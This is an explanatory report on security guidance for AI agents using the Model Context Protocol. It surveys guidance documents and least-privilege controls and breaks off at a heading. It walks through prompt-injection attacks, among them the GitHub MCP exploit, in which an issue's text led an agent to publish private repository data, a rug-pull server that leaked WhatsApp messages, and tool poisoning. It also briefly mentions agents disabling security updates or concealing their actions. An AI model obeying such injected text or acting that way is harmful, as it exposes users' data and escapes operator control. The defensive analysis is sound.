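# Security frameworks for AI agents and the Model Context Protocol, and why standards lag the tools

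## How does an AI agent use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to find and call outside tools, such as a database, a calendar or a weather service. The application is often an AI agent, which is a language model running in a software loop that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. On each pass, the software gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a request for one of them. The software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model works from. The loop ends when the model answers instead of requesting another tool.

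A model without tools can only write text. Granados (2026) points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that such a model lists steps and the user carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security paper from the US National Security Agency, uses travel planning to show what tools add. From a prompt of a few words, an assistant uses several tools to work out the user's location and the nearest international airport, retrieve visa requirements, recommend flights and compile an itinerary.

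### Origin, governance and adoption

Before MCP, developers wrote separate code for each pairing of an application with a tool. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes this as an M×N problem, because connecting M applications to N tools took up to M × N custom integrations. Five applications and twenty tools could need 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, so the same set needs 25. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, explaining that every new data source had required its own custom implementation. The Model Context Protocol project compares the result to a USB-C port, one connector for many devices.

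MCP began as an internal Anthropic project. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) to govern the protocol, which Anthropic donated. The new foundation's top-tier members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies that compete in AI now share responsibility for the protocol.

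At that time the Agentic AI Foundation counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers and listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and VS Code among the products that had adopted MCP. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version on 28 July 2026 and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. It also said that Claude's own directory listed more than 950 servers, which millions of people used every day. Download counts overstate use, since automated systems fetch the same library again each time they rebuild a program. A figure closer to actual use comes from Honeycomb, a service for monitoring software, where agents now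 make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries.

Li and colleagues note that MCP does not require servers to be reviewed before publication, and that people typically install them straight from source repositories. The earlier ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, kept all plugin code on the providers' own machines, and every plugin had to pass a review before it entered the store. MCP's openness probably sped up adoption, but it also means that whoever connects a server has to judge it themselves.

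### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application, and a server is a program that offers it tools. The host contains a separate client for each connection, and each client exchanges MCP messages with only one server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example. The editor creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when the user adds a server for local files. Servers can also supply reference data and prompt templates, but agents act through tools.

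This division has a security purpose. The design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) state that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and controls any exchange between servers. The model's context, which is the text it works from at a given moment, is not divided this way. Hosts commonly combine the tools of all connected servers into one list, so the context can contain text from trusted and unknown servers together.

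A local server is a program that the host starts on the user's machine. The two exchange messages through the program's standard input and output (stdio). According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a local server should take its credentials from its environment, meaning settings, such as a secret key, that it receives when it starts. It may also run with the user's access to the system. A remote server runs elsewhere and typically serves many clients at once, which reach it over HTTP at a single address. A malicious local server may therefore be able to open the user's files directly, whereas a remote one is limited to what the agent sends it and what its credentials give it access to.

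### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent about the weather in Seattle, and the host is connected to a remote weather server. Under the current version of the specification, dated 2026-07-28, the client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool, which includes its name (`get_weather`), a plain-language description of what it does, and an input schema specifying the inputs it accepts. Here the schema requires one text input, the location. The host places these definitions in the model's context along with the user's question.

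The model then picks a tool. In the terms of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tools are "model-controlled": the model can discover and invoke them on its own, going by the context and the user's prompt. It does not contact the server itself. It writes out the name of the tool and the inputs, and the host intercepts this output, asks the user for confirmation if its designers built in that step, and hands the call to the right client. The client sends a message like the following, which uses the format in the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026):

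```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "Seattle" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "WeatherAssistant",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
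    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of JSON-RPC, a simple message format that lets one program call functions in another. The server repeats the `id` in its reply so that the client can match the reply to the request. The `method` field gives the operation, in this case calling a tool, and `params` holds the tool's `name` and the `arguments`, which must fit the input schema.

The `_meta` block describes the request itself. `protocolVersion` is the version of MCP in use, and `clientInfo` gives the name and version of the client program. `clientCapabilities` lists optional features that the client supports, such as passing a server's question to the user; the empty braces mean that it supports none. Because each request carries this information, the server does not need to keep track of earlier messages. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) explains that in previous versions,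 a client reaching a remote server first established a session.

The protocol does not verify the name a client reports for itself, so the specification advises against using it for security decisions. None of the fields shows whether a person approved the call or what text led the model to make it. The client also copies the method and the tool name into the HTTP headers, the labelled lines that precede a web message. A gateway, a service that sits in front of MCP servers and checks their traffic in one place, can read them without reading the message itself.

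The server looks up the weather and returns a result with the same `id`, a marker that the call is complete, and a short text giving the temperature and conditions. If this client had declared that it can ask the user questions, the server could return a question instead, and the client would repeat the call with the answer attached. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

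Security guidance for MCP repeatedly addresses what a tool may do, whose credentials a tool call uses, and what text reaches the model.

| Stage of the call | What happens | Security question |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The client fetches the tool definitions and the host puts them in the context | What text reaches the model? |
| Choice | The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments | What may the tool do? |
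| Request | The client sends the call, with proof of authority if the server demands it | Whose credentials does the call use? |
| Action | The server carries out the operation | What may the tool do, and with whose credentials? |
| Result | The host adds the server's reply to the context | What text reaches the model? |

### What the tool may do

The specification's sample weather lookup can do little damage. Another sample tool, `execute_sql`, takes a database command as its input, which could read a table or delete it. Both commands are valid text under the input schema, because it restricts the form of a request but not its effect.

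A tool's definition can't guarantee what the tool will do, because the server's author writes it. The definition may include annotations that describe the tool's behaviour, but the Model Context Protocol rules on tools require clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The same rules recommend that a person always be able to deny a call. Firmer limits have to come from outside the definition, such as from the database account's permissions or the operating system.

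### Whose credentials the call uses

An access token is a string that gives its holder limited access to a service, much like a hotel key card. The card opens the guest's room and the gym but no other rooms, just as a token allows only certain actions, called its scope. The card works only in that hotel, just as a token is meant for a particular service, called its audience. The lock does not check who is holding the card, so a thief can use it as easily as the guest.

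MCP handles tokens through OAuth, the family of internet standards by which a user lets a program act on an account without giving it the password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays out the sequence for a remote server:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and can indicate the scope it requires, for example `files:read`.
2. The client opens the user's browser, and the user approves the access.
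3. An authorization server, the service that issues tokens, gives the client a token for that particular MCP server.
4. The client attaches the token to every request it sends from then on.

If the client's token is limited to `files:read` and the agent later tries to change a file, the client must obtain a token that also covers `files:write`. An MCP server must reject any token issued for another service.

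Authorization is optional in the specification, however. Even when a server uses it, a valid token proves only that the user gave the client access. Whether the user wanted a particular call depends on what led the model to make it.

### What text reaches the model

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. For example, the weather server's reply might contain, after the temperature, a sentence telling the assistant to find the user's latest emails and send them to an address. A conventional program would display or discard that sentence, but an agent with access to email might follow it.

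The weakness comes from the way language models take in text. The host joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and the model computes what comes next from the whole sequence. Hosts mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give a tool result less authority than a user's request. But the markers are part of the same input, and a model's tendency to follow them is learned from examples, so an attacker can look for wording on which it fails. Current language models have no equivalent of the guarantee in database software, where a programmer can send a command and a value separately and the software will never run the value as a command.

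Li and colleagues credit MCP with a partial boundary between data and instructions, because the model calls typed operations with defined parameters instead of working from free-form directives. This holds for outgoing requests, where a schema that requires a number rejects a sentence. The boundary is weaker for results. A server can declare a schema for them too, but in one of the specification's weather examples, only the temperature must be a number, while the conditions field accepts any string, including one that contains an instruction. Tool descriptions are also free text, so an attacker who controls one can pass instructions to the model before it calls any tool, a technique known as tool poisoning. The NSA paper extends the concern to chains of agents, in which one agent's output, including any injected instruction, becomes another's input.

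### Specification, guidance and formal standard

A protocol specification defines the messages that programs exchange, so that software from different authors can work together. MCP's maintainers publish its specification in dated revisions. The July 2026 revision is the fifth since November 2024, or about one every five months. The maintainers grade their rules with the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. A server that breaks a MUST rule does not conform, but it may still run, and people may still connect to it. Several safeguards are only SHOULD rules, including giving the user a chance to deny a tool call. In the project's documentation, which the NSA quotes, the maintainers concede that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

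Guidance is published security advice that is binding only when a contract, a regulator or an employer requires it. The NSA paper is guidance, so it cannot change the protocol, but it can cover matters outside the message format. It advises organisations to choose MCP projects that are still maintained and to give the code of MCP servers their most stringent review.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is often called a standard, but it is not a formal one, because no recognised standards body has adopted it through its consensus procedure. The NSA authors call it the de facto standard, meaning that it is widely used. Parts of MCP rest on formal standards. Its rule on token audience, for example, comes from RFC 8707, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. But MCP's authorization rules also require OAuth 2.1, which they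 cite as a numbered IETF draft, so the current revision depends in part on a text that the IETF can still change.

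## What security guidance exists, and how binding is it?

Security guidance for MCP comes from the protocol's maintainers, industry groups and government cyber security agencies. Some of it covers MCP itself, while the rest covers AI agents or language models in general and applies to MCP because agents use it. Most of the main documents are dated between December 2025 and August 2026. Their publishers offer them as advice.

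### The protocol's own security page

The Model Context Protocol project publishes a page of security best practices alongside its specification. It is written mainly for developers who build authorization into clients and servers, people who run servers, and security professionals who assess them. The page explains how each attack works and lists countermeasures, using the specification's terms MUST and SHOULD to show how binding they are.

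Much of the page concerns credentials. One attack it describes exploits a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose an MCP server connects clients to an online file store, and the store has a record that the user once approved the server. If an attacker then gets the user to click a link for a new client, the store skips its consent screen and the attacker gains access to the user's files. To prevent this, the server must keep its own list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the store.

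Other attacks exploit the ordinary software around the model. A malicious server can send a client URLs that point inside a company's network, and fetching them may expose the company's cloud credentials. An attacker can also hide a harmful command in the settings that start a local server.

Under the page's rules for that last attack, a client that sets up local servers with one click MUST show the user the full command and wait for approval. This does little to protect someone who can't understand the command. The client SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, but this is not required. Some MUST rules are also hard to test. Clients that run on a server MUST "consider" the risk from internal web addresses and take appropriate measures, but blocking private network addresses is only a SHOULD.

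### Three lists of ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its ranking of web application risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. More than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners contributed, and the review board included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the UK's Alan Turing Institute, according to the launch announcement (OWASP, 2025). A second list, the OWASP MCP Top 10, is still in beta, the third of five planned phases. A third list covers applications of large language models (LLMs) in general, and its latest edition came out on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

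| No. | Agentic applications | MCP (beta) | LLM applications, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Tool misuse | Privilege escalation via scope creep | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | Tool poisoning | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Software supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | Supply chain risks |
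| 5 | Unexpected code execution | Command injection and execution | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Prompt injection via contextual payloads | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Insufficient authentication and authorization | Misinformation |
| 8 | Cascading failures | Lack of audit and telemetry | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | Shadow MCP servers | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
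| 10 | Rogue agents | Context injection and over-sharing | Improper output handling |

The agentic list is for people who build, defend or make decisions about agents. Several of its risks follow from an agent's ability to act over many steps. In goal hijack, hidden text changes the agent's goal. In memory poisoning, false information stored in the agent's memory alters its behaviour long after the first interaction. In human-agent trust exploitation, an agent's confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. A rogue agent conceals its actions or pursues its own aims.

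In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the project's three leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), write that the risks are not theoretical and name an incident for six of the ten. One is an exploit of the GitHub MCP server, which they place under supply chain vulnerabilities. According to the NSA, the exploit was possible because users gave the server blanket access to their accounts, so a compromised tool could read private code repositories and publish the contents in public ones. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name no incident for identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or trust exploitation, so their evidence for those four risks is thinner.

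The MCP list is closer to the daily work of running servers. Scope creep occurs when temporary or loosely defined permissions grow over time. Shadow servers are set up by staff without approval, often with default passwords. Over-sharing occurs when information from one task or user reaches another through a shared context. An organisation could check its own systems for any of these. The list is still in beta, so the names and boundaries of its entries may change.

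For its 2026 LLM list, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents for the first time. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection kept first place. Excessive agency, where an application gives a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, is now third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly on this risk. Incident data is biased because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, but it is a firmer basis than opinion alone.

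### A threat model for MCP

A list of ten is a starting point for a security team, but it leaves out many of the ways an MCP connection can fail. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, covers more of them. The Coalition is an industry group within OASIS, a standards consortium, and the paper's editors and contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google, IBM, Cisco and Amazon. The paper is for security professionals and developers who create MCP servers or connect to them, and in the longer term for MCP's maintainers. The Coalition's governing board approved it on 8 January 2026, but the text is still marked "Draft".

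The Coalition sorts threats into twelve categories, which it numbers T1 to T12:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| T1. Improper authentication and identity management | An attacker impersonates a legitimate client |
| T2. Missing or improper access control | One customer can read another's data |
| T3. Input validation failures | A tool runs a command hidden in its input |
| T4. Failure to separate data from instructions | A tool definition contains an injected instruction |
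| T5. Inadequate data protection | A server exposes files outside its folder |
| T6. Missing integrity checks | A client connects to a lookalike server |
| T7. Session and transport security failures | Someone intercepts messages between client and server |
| T8. Network isolation failures | A server accepts connections from the whole network |
| T9. Trust boundary and privilege design failures | A developer relies on the model to use a powerful tool safely |
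| T10. Missing limits on resources | An attacker triggers so many calls that the bill soars |
| T11. Supply chain and lifecycle failures | A server depends on a compromised software package |
| T12. Insufficient logging and monitoring | Investigators can't reconstruct what an agent did |

The Coalition counts 34 threats across these categories and groups them by how much they depend on MCP. Seven are specific to the protocol's design, including tool poisoning and lookalike servers. Eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, including prompt injection and the fatigue that leads users to approve every request. The other 19 are conventional threats, such as stolen tokens and missing encryption.

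More than half of the threats, then, are ones that security teams already know how to handle. Two of the paper's three examples are of this kind. In May 2025, a flaw in Asana, a work management service, let data cross between customer organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them. A flaw in a WordPress plugin with MCP support let attackers raise their own privileges and affected more than 100,000 sites. Only the third example depended on the language model. Researchers showed that instructions in a customer support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to reveal private database tables through an MCP server.

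The controls that the Coalition proposes range from tools with one clearly defined purpose to special hardware that isolates a server even from the machine's operator. Its list of governance measures says organisations "must" run clients and servers on such hardware. This is not binding like a MUST in the MCP specification, since a server without the hardware can still conform to MCP. Few small developers could meet the demand, and readers have to decide which controls suit the risk.

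### Guidance from governments

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance on agents, as CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced. The other was the NSA. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that design, build, deploy or run agents. The agencies group the risks into five categories:

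- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour risks** arise when an agent acts in ways its developers did not expect. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
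- **Structural risks** come from connections between agents and tools, through which one agent's error can spread to others.
- **Accountability risks** arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can tell which one caused a mistake.

The agencies organise the guidance by stage (design, development, deployment and operation) and identify the readers each stage mainly concerns. They recommend just over 100 practices in total but do not rank them. An appendix lists ordinary security measures that an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents.

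In the introduction, the agencies give their most restrictive advice, which is that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But the agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations have already exceeded that limit. For them, the detailed recommendations are more useful. These include requiring human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, with the system's designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions those are.

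The joint guidance treats agents in general and names no MCP revision. The NSA covered the protocol in its own paper later in May 2026. It sets out eight areas of concern, including access control, approval, tokens and logs, and then gives nine recommendations:

1. Choose MCP projects that are still maintained.
2. Separate components that deserve different levels of trust.
3. Validate the inputs to every tool.
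4. Restrict and sandbox tools.
5. Sign and verify messages.
6. Filter the output of tools before anything else uses it.
7. Log every call.
8. Track and patch vulnerabilities.
9. Scan the network for open or unauthorised servers.

Most of these need no change to MCP, and an organisation can apply them with standard security products. Signing is an exception because MCP has no built-in message signatures. The NSA proposes adding them to the message content, which works where one organisation controls both the client and the server. An outside server that doesn't support the scheme would neither produce the signatures nor check them.

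All the agencies behind the joint guidance come from English-speaking countries that have long shared intelligence. Their reading list includes a UK code of practice and baseline security requirements for AI systems from ETSI, a European standards body. Both documents cover AI systems as a whole rather than tool connections.

### Guides for security teams and auditors

Many companies already organise their security around a general set of controls and would rather extend it than adopt a separate scheme for AI. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, maintains one such set, the CIS Controls. On 20 April 2026, it released three companion guides, written with the security companies Astrix Security and Cequence Security (CIS, 2026). One covers language models. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* covers planning, tool calls and multi-step workflows, and the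 *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* applies version 8.1 of the Controls to systems that use MCP.

An overview of the MCP guide, CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol*, divides its advice into four parts. The first rests on the principle that "a model request is not an authorization decision", so the server or a gateway has to check who is asking and what they may do. The second part covers connection security, and the fourth covers the review of tools, reference data and prompt templates.

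The third part addresses the rug pull, a change to a tool's definition or behaviour after the user has approved it. CIS asks organisations to keep a list of approved servers, record what each one offers, watch for changes and block new capabilities by default. The NSA recounts an experiment in which researchers built a malicious server that displayed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use, a change that a check at installation alone would have missed. The harmful instruction caused the client to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages, which a second server in the same application could access.

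ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, also published *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* in 2026. The paper contains a set of controls, a checklist for secure default settings and a guide to classifying and handling data.

### How much force the documents have

| Document | Date | Publisher | MCP revision | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security best practices | Updated with the protocol | Model Context Protocol | 2026-07-28 | Project rules and advice |
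| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 9 December 2025 | OWASP | Agents in general | Advice |
| MCP Security | 8 January 2026 | Coalition for Secure AI | 2025-06-18 and 2025-11-25 | Advice, marked as a draft |
| MCP Companion Guide | 20 April 2026 | CIS, Astrix and Cequence | 2025-11-25 or earlier, judging by its advice on sessions | Advice |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | 1 May 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate and five partners | None named | Advice |
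| MCP: Security Design Considerations | May 2026 | NSA | 2025-11-25 | Advice |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 3 August 2026 | OWASP | LLM applications in general | Advice |
| MCP Top 10 | In beta | OWASP | None named | Advice |
| Recommendations for Securing AI Agents | 2026 | ISACA | Agents in general | Advice |

None of the publishers presents its document as a legal requirement. The governments behind the joint guidance describe it as general material and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The NSA has more authority than the other publishers over US national security systems, the Department of War and the defence industry, because its responsibilities include issuing security specifications for them. But in its MCP paper it only recommends measures.

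A customer can write any of these documents into a purchase contract, and an auditor can use one as a test. Precise rules work best for this. For example, an auditor can check that a server rejects tokens meant for other services by sending it one. A contract that requires a supplier to "address the OWASP Top 10" is much harder to enforce, because the OWASP lists name risks and each risk has many possible remedies. The CIS guide has the advantage that organisations already reporting on the CIS Controls can add MCP to an existing audit.

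A law can also require security without naming any of these documents. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before MCP existed. It sets cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems but leaves much of the method open. A company with such duties might cite the guidance to show that it took reasonable care, but following the guidance would not prove compliance.

So far, the examples of uptake are voluntary. Microsoft's *MCP01*, part of a guide for Azure cloud users, takes its title and subject from the first entry of the OWASP MCP list and explains how to keep secrets out of server code. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats or build it into their products, and that the web hosting company GoDaddy has deployed OWASP's proposed naming service for agents. These are signs of influence among large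 technology companies, but they give little indication of what the developers of thousands of small MCP servers do.

### What the documents cover

The documents overlap heavily but differ in emphasis. In the table, numbers refer to entries in the OWASP lists, and T-numbers refer to the Coalition's categories.

| Document | Permissions | Prompt injection | Credentials | Logging | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
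| MCP security page | Sandboxes for local servers | See the specification's rules on tools | Main subject | Brief, under misuse of tokens | Malicious local servers |
| OWASP agentic list | 2, 3 | 1, 6 | 3 | No separate entry | 4 |
| OWASP MCP list | 2 | 3, 6 | 1, 7 | 8 | 4 |
| OWASP LLM list | 3 | 1 | No separate entry | No separate entry | 4 |
| Coalition for Secure AI | T2, T9 | T4 | T1 | T12 | T6, T11 |
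| Joint guidance | Least privilege, human approval | Input filters, trust levels for data | A separate identity for each agent | Records of actions and decisions | Register of approved components |
| NSA | Sandboxes, least privilege | Filters on tool output | A concern, with no separate recommendation | Every call and its inputs | Maintained projects, code review |
| CIS | Decided by server or gateway | Review of tools and prompts | Token checks | Identifiers, not sensitive content | Approved lists, signed software |

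The publishers largely agree that an agent should have only the access its task requires, and that something other than the model should enforce the limit. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they draw on one another. The NSA co-wrote the joint guidance and cites the Coalition's paper, while the joint guidance refers readers to OWASP for lists of threats. One of the OWASP reviewers also leads work at the Coalition. Security vendors that sell some of the recommended controls also helped write or sponsor several of the documents. A stronger reason to limit access is that it reduces the damage from any successful attack, including one that nobody foresaw.

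The advice conflicts on logging. The NSA wants a record of every tool call with its exact inputs, and the Coalition also wants the prompt that led to it. CIS advises logging identifiers and leaving out sensitive content. Investigators need the inputs to work out what an agent did, but those inputs can contain customer data or passwords, and the OWASP MCP list includes secrets in protocol logs under its first risk. An organisation that wants to keep the inputs while protecting sensitive data would have to remove secrets before storing a record and limit who can read the rest.

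The publishers also differ on where a server should run. The NSA advises organisations to prefer a local server for private data, because less information leaves their control. The Coalition considers a fully local set-up suitable for development and personal use, but warns that it may be too weak for sensitive data in production, since the server typically runs with the user's privileges. The NSA is concerned about leaks to an outside provider, while the Coalition is concerned about a malicious program on the user's machine. A sandboxed server on the organisation's own infrastructure would reduce both risks, and both publishers recommend sandboxes.

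The joint guidance relies on human approval for actions with serious consequences. The Coalition also recommends it but warns that safety should not depend on the user alone, because people who see frequent requests start to approve them without reading them.

Neither the joint guidance nor the NSA paper reports how much any control reduces successful attacks. Part of the reason, as the agencies acknowledge, is that methods for evaluating agent security are still developing and only partly reflect real conditions. The NSA also warns that security proxies designed for MCP are at an early stage. Without such figures or a ranking, an organisation that can implement only ten of the hundred or so joint recommendations has to use its own judgement to choose them.

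## How should an agent's tool permissions be limited?

Least privilege, which means limiting an agent to the access its task requires, matters because an MCP server acts with the authority it has, whatever the user intended. A local server typically runs with the user's rights on the machine, and a server for an online service often uses the user's account. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document, and the agent, through a mistake or an injected instruction, sends a request to delete it. The request doesn't include the user's intent, so the storage service checks that the account may delete files and then deletes the document.

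Some developers rely on the model to prevent this, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists that reliance among its MCP-specific threats. Attackers can manipulate even capable models, and models make errors of judgement. Someone may also switch to a weaker model that lacks the same safeguards, while the server's code stays the same. A server's purpose can change too. In the NSA's example, a developer deploys a weather server without restrictions, and someone later reuses it to process sensitive data about people at a location.

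An organisation can limit an agent's permissions outside the model by deciding which servers to admit, which tools to expose, what each tool may read or change, and which calls need a person's approval. The operating system and the network can then block some of what gets past those checks.

### Which servers to admit

Installing a local MCP server means running somebody else's program. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Such a server can open the user's files before the model has called any tool, so rules about tool calls cannot prevent this.

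An attacker can put harmful code in the server package itself or in the command that starts it. The attacker may also give the package a name very close to that of a well-known server, so that a user or a model confuses the two. This is called typosquatting. Public registries, the catalogues where people find servers, have done little to keep malicious packages out. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the security company OX Security tried to place a proof-of-concept malicious server in 11 registries, and nine accepted it. The company advises people to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's MCP Registry. That helps against lookalikes, but a genuine server could still receive a harmful update.

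An organisation gets firmer control by keeping its own list of permitted servers. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that OX's researchers recommend a manifest, a fixed configuration file that names every server an application may start. A user or an agent can then choose a name from the file but cannot supply a new command. However, somebody has to review each addition, which slows down staff who want to try a new tool.

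### Which tools to expose, and what to do when they change

A server often offers more tools than a task needs. If an agent only has to answer questions about a database, the host can omit the tool that deletes records from the list it gives the model. But hiding a tool doesn't disable it, so the server or a gateway should also reject any call to it.

An agent may call the wrong tool when two tools share a name. Suppose a company has an internal tool called `export_report`, and an attacker publishes another with the same name. Some agent software automatically looks up tool names in public registries as well as in local code, and the NSA reports that attackers have used such name collisions to get their own code loaded. Many clients can't specify a unique identifier for a tool or strict priorities among sources. A safer client would combine the server's identity with the tool's name, as in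 `finance/export_report`, and stop with an error if two tools still matched.

Approval can also go out of date, and a rug pull exploits this. The NSA notes that a server a client already trusts can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without fresh approval, and that users often never learn of the change.

The usual defence is to pin the tool's definition. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name, description and input schema. It computes the hash again each time the server lists its tools. If even one character has changed, the hash differs, and the host blocks the tool, shows the user the change and asks for approval again. Direnv, a utility that loads settings when a developer enters a project folder, already checks its configuration files this way. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*,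 rates direnv's check as strong and the per-server approval in Claude Desktop and Cursor as medium, and suggests that MCP could adopt something similar to direnv's check.

Pinning would have caught the malicious server in the WhatsApp experiment, because that server changed its instructions after its second use. It would not catch a server that kept its definition but changed the code behind it. For a local server, the organisation can pin the package too, so no update runs until somebody approves it. The operator of a remote server can change its code at any time without the client seeing the change. The remaining protection against a remote server is to limit the data and accounts it can reach.

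### What a tool may read and write

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. Its MCP server lets an agent read and edit them and handle issues, the posts in which people report problems with a project. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack that used this server to extract private data. The attack did not depend on a bug in the server's code. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server could reach private information because it worked on the user's account. The demonstration went as follows:

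1. A user with a public and a private repository connected the GitHub server to Claude Desktop, using a grant that covered both.
2. An attacker posted an issue in the public repository. It praised the project, complained that its author was not widely recognised, and asked the reader to look at the README, or introductory file, of every repository the author had. It then asked for a new chapter with the findings.
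3. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues, which brought the attacker's text into the model's context.
4. The agent followed the text and read the private repository.
5. The agent published private information in the public repository, where the attacker could read it.

Now suppose the user had limited the grant to the public repository, the only one the task involved. The attacker could still post the issue, and the model might still follow its instructions. But when the agent tried to read the private repository, GitHub would refuse the request. The agent could still write to the public repository, but it would have no data from the private one to put there.

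With the narrower grant, the agent could still add the attacker's text to the public project. A read-only grant would prevent that too, and would be enough if the agent only needed to summarise issues.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Willison, 2025) calls the combination behind this attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The one-repository grant removes access to the private data. A read-only grant stops the agent from sending information out through GitHub, but an email server connected to the same host would provide another way. An organisation therefore has to consider the permissions of all its connected servers together, because two servers that are safe on their own may together provide all three.

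Developers who work on many repositories will find a single-repository grant inconvenient. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports a compromise from the researchers, which is to limit an agent to one repository per session. The agent can then work on a private project in one session and a public one in another, but it never holds data from both in the same context.

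In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a free check that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, and blocks any it finds. This would stop an agent from publishing a password found in a private file. It would probably miss a customer's name or an unannounced product plan, because such text has no fixed format for a scanner to recognise.

### What a tool may accept as input

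A tool with a narrow purpose can still do great damage if its server does not check the inputs. For example, the developer of a file-compression tool might join the word "compress" and the file name into one line of text and pass it to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell treats certain characters as separators between commands. An attacker can therefore supply a "file name" that contains a second command, and the shell will run both.

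The tool's input schema usually doesn't prevent this, because it may require only that the file name be text. The developer should call the compression program directly and pass the name as a separate value, which the shell never interprets. The server should also reject any file outside the tool's intended folder. The NSA reports that attackers ran arbitrary commands through open-source MCP agents whose tools executed unchecked parameters.

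The same weakness can occur in the software around a server. MCP Inspector, a program that developers use to test servers they are building, had a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-49596. According to the NSA, Inspector did not verify its inputs, so an attacker could send it a crafted message and run code on the machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. Narrower permissions for the server under test would not have been enough, because the flaw was in Inspector. Developers' machines often hold source code and credentials, so test tools need the same care as servers.

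### When a person must approve

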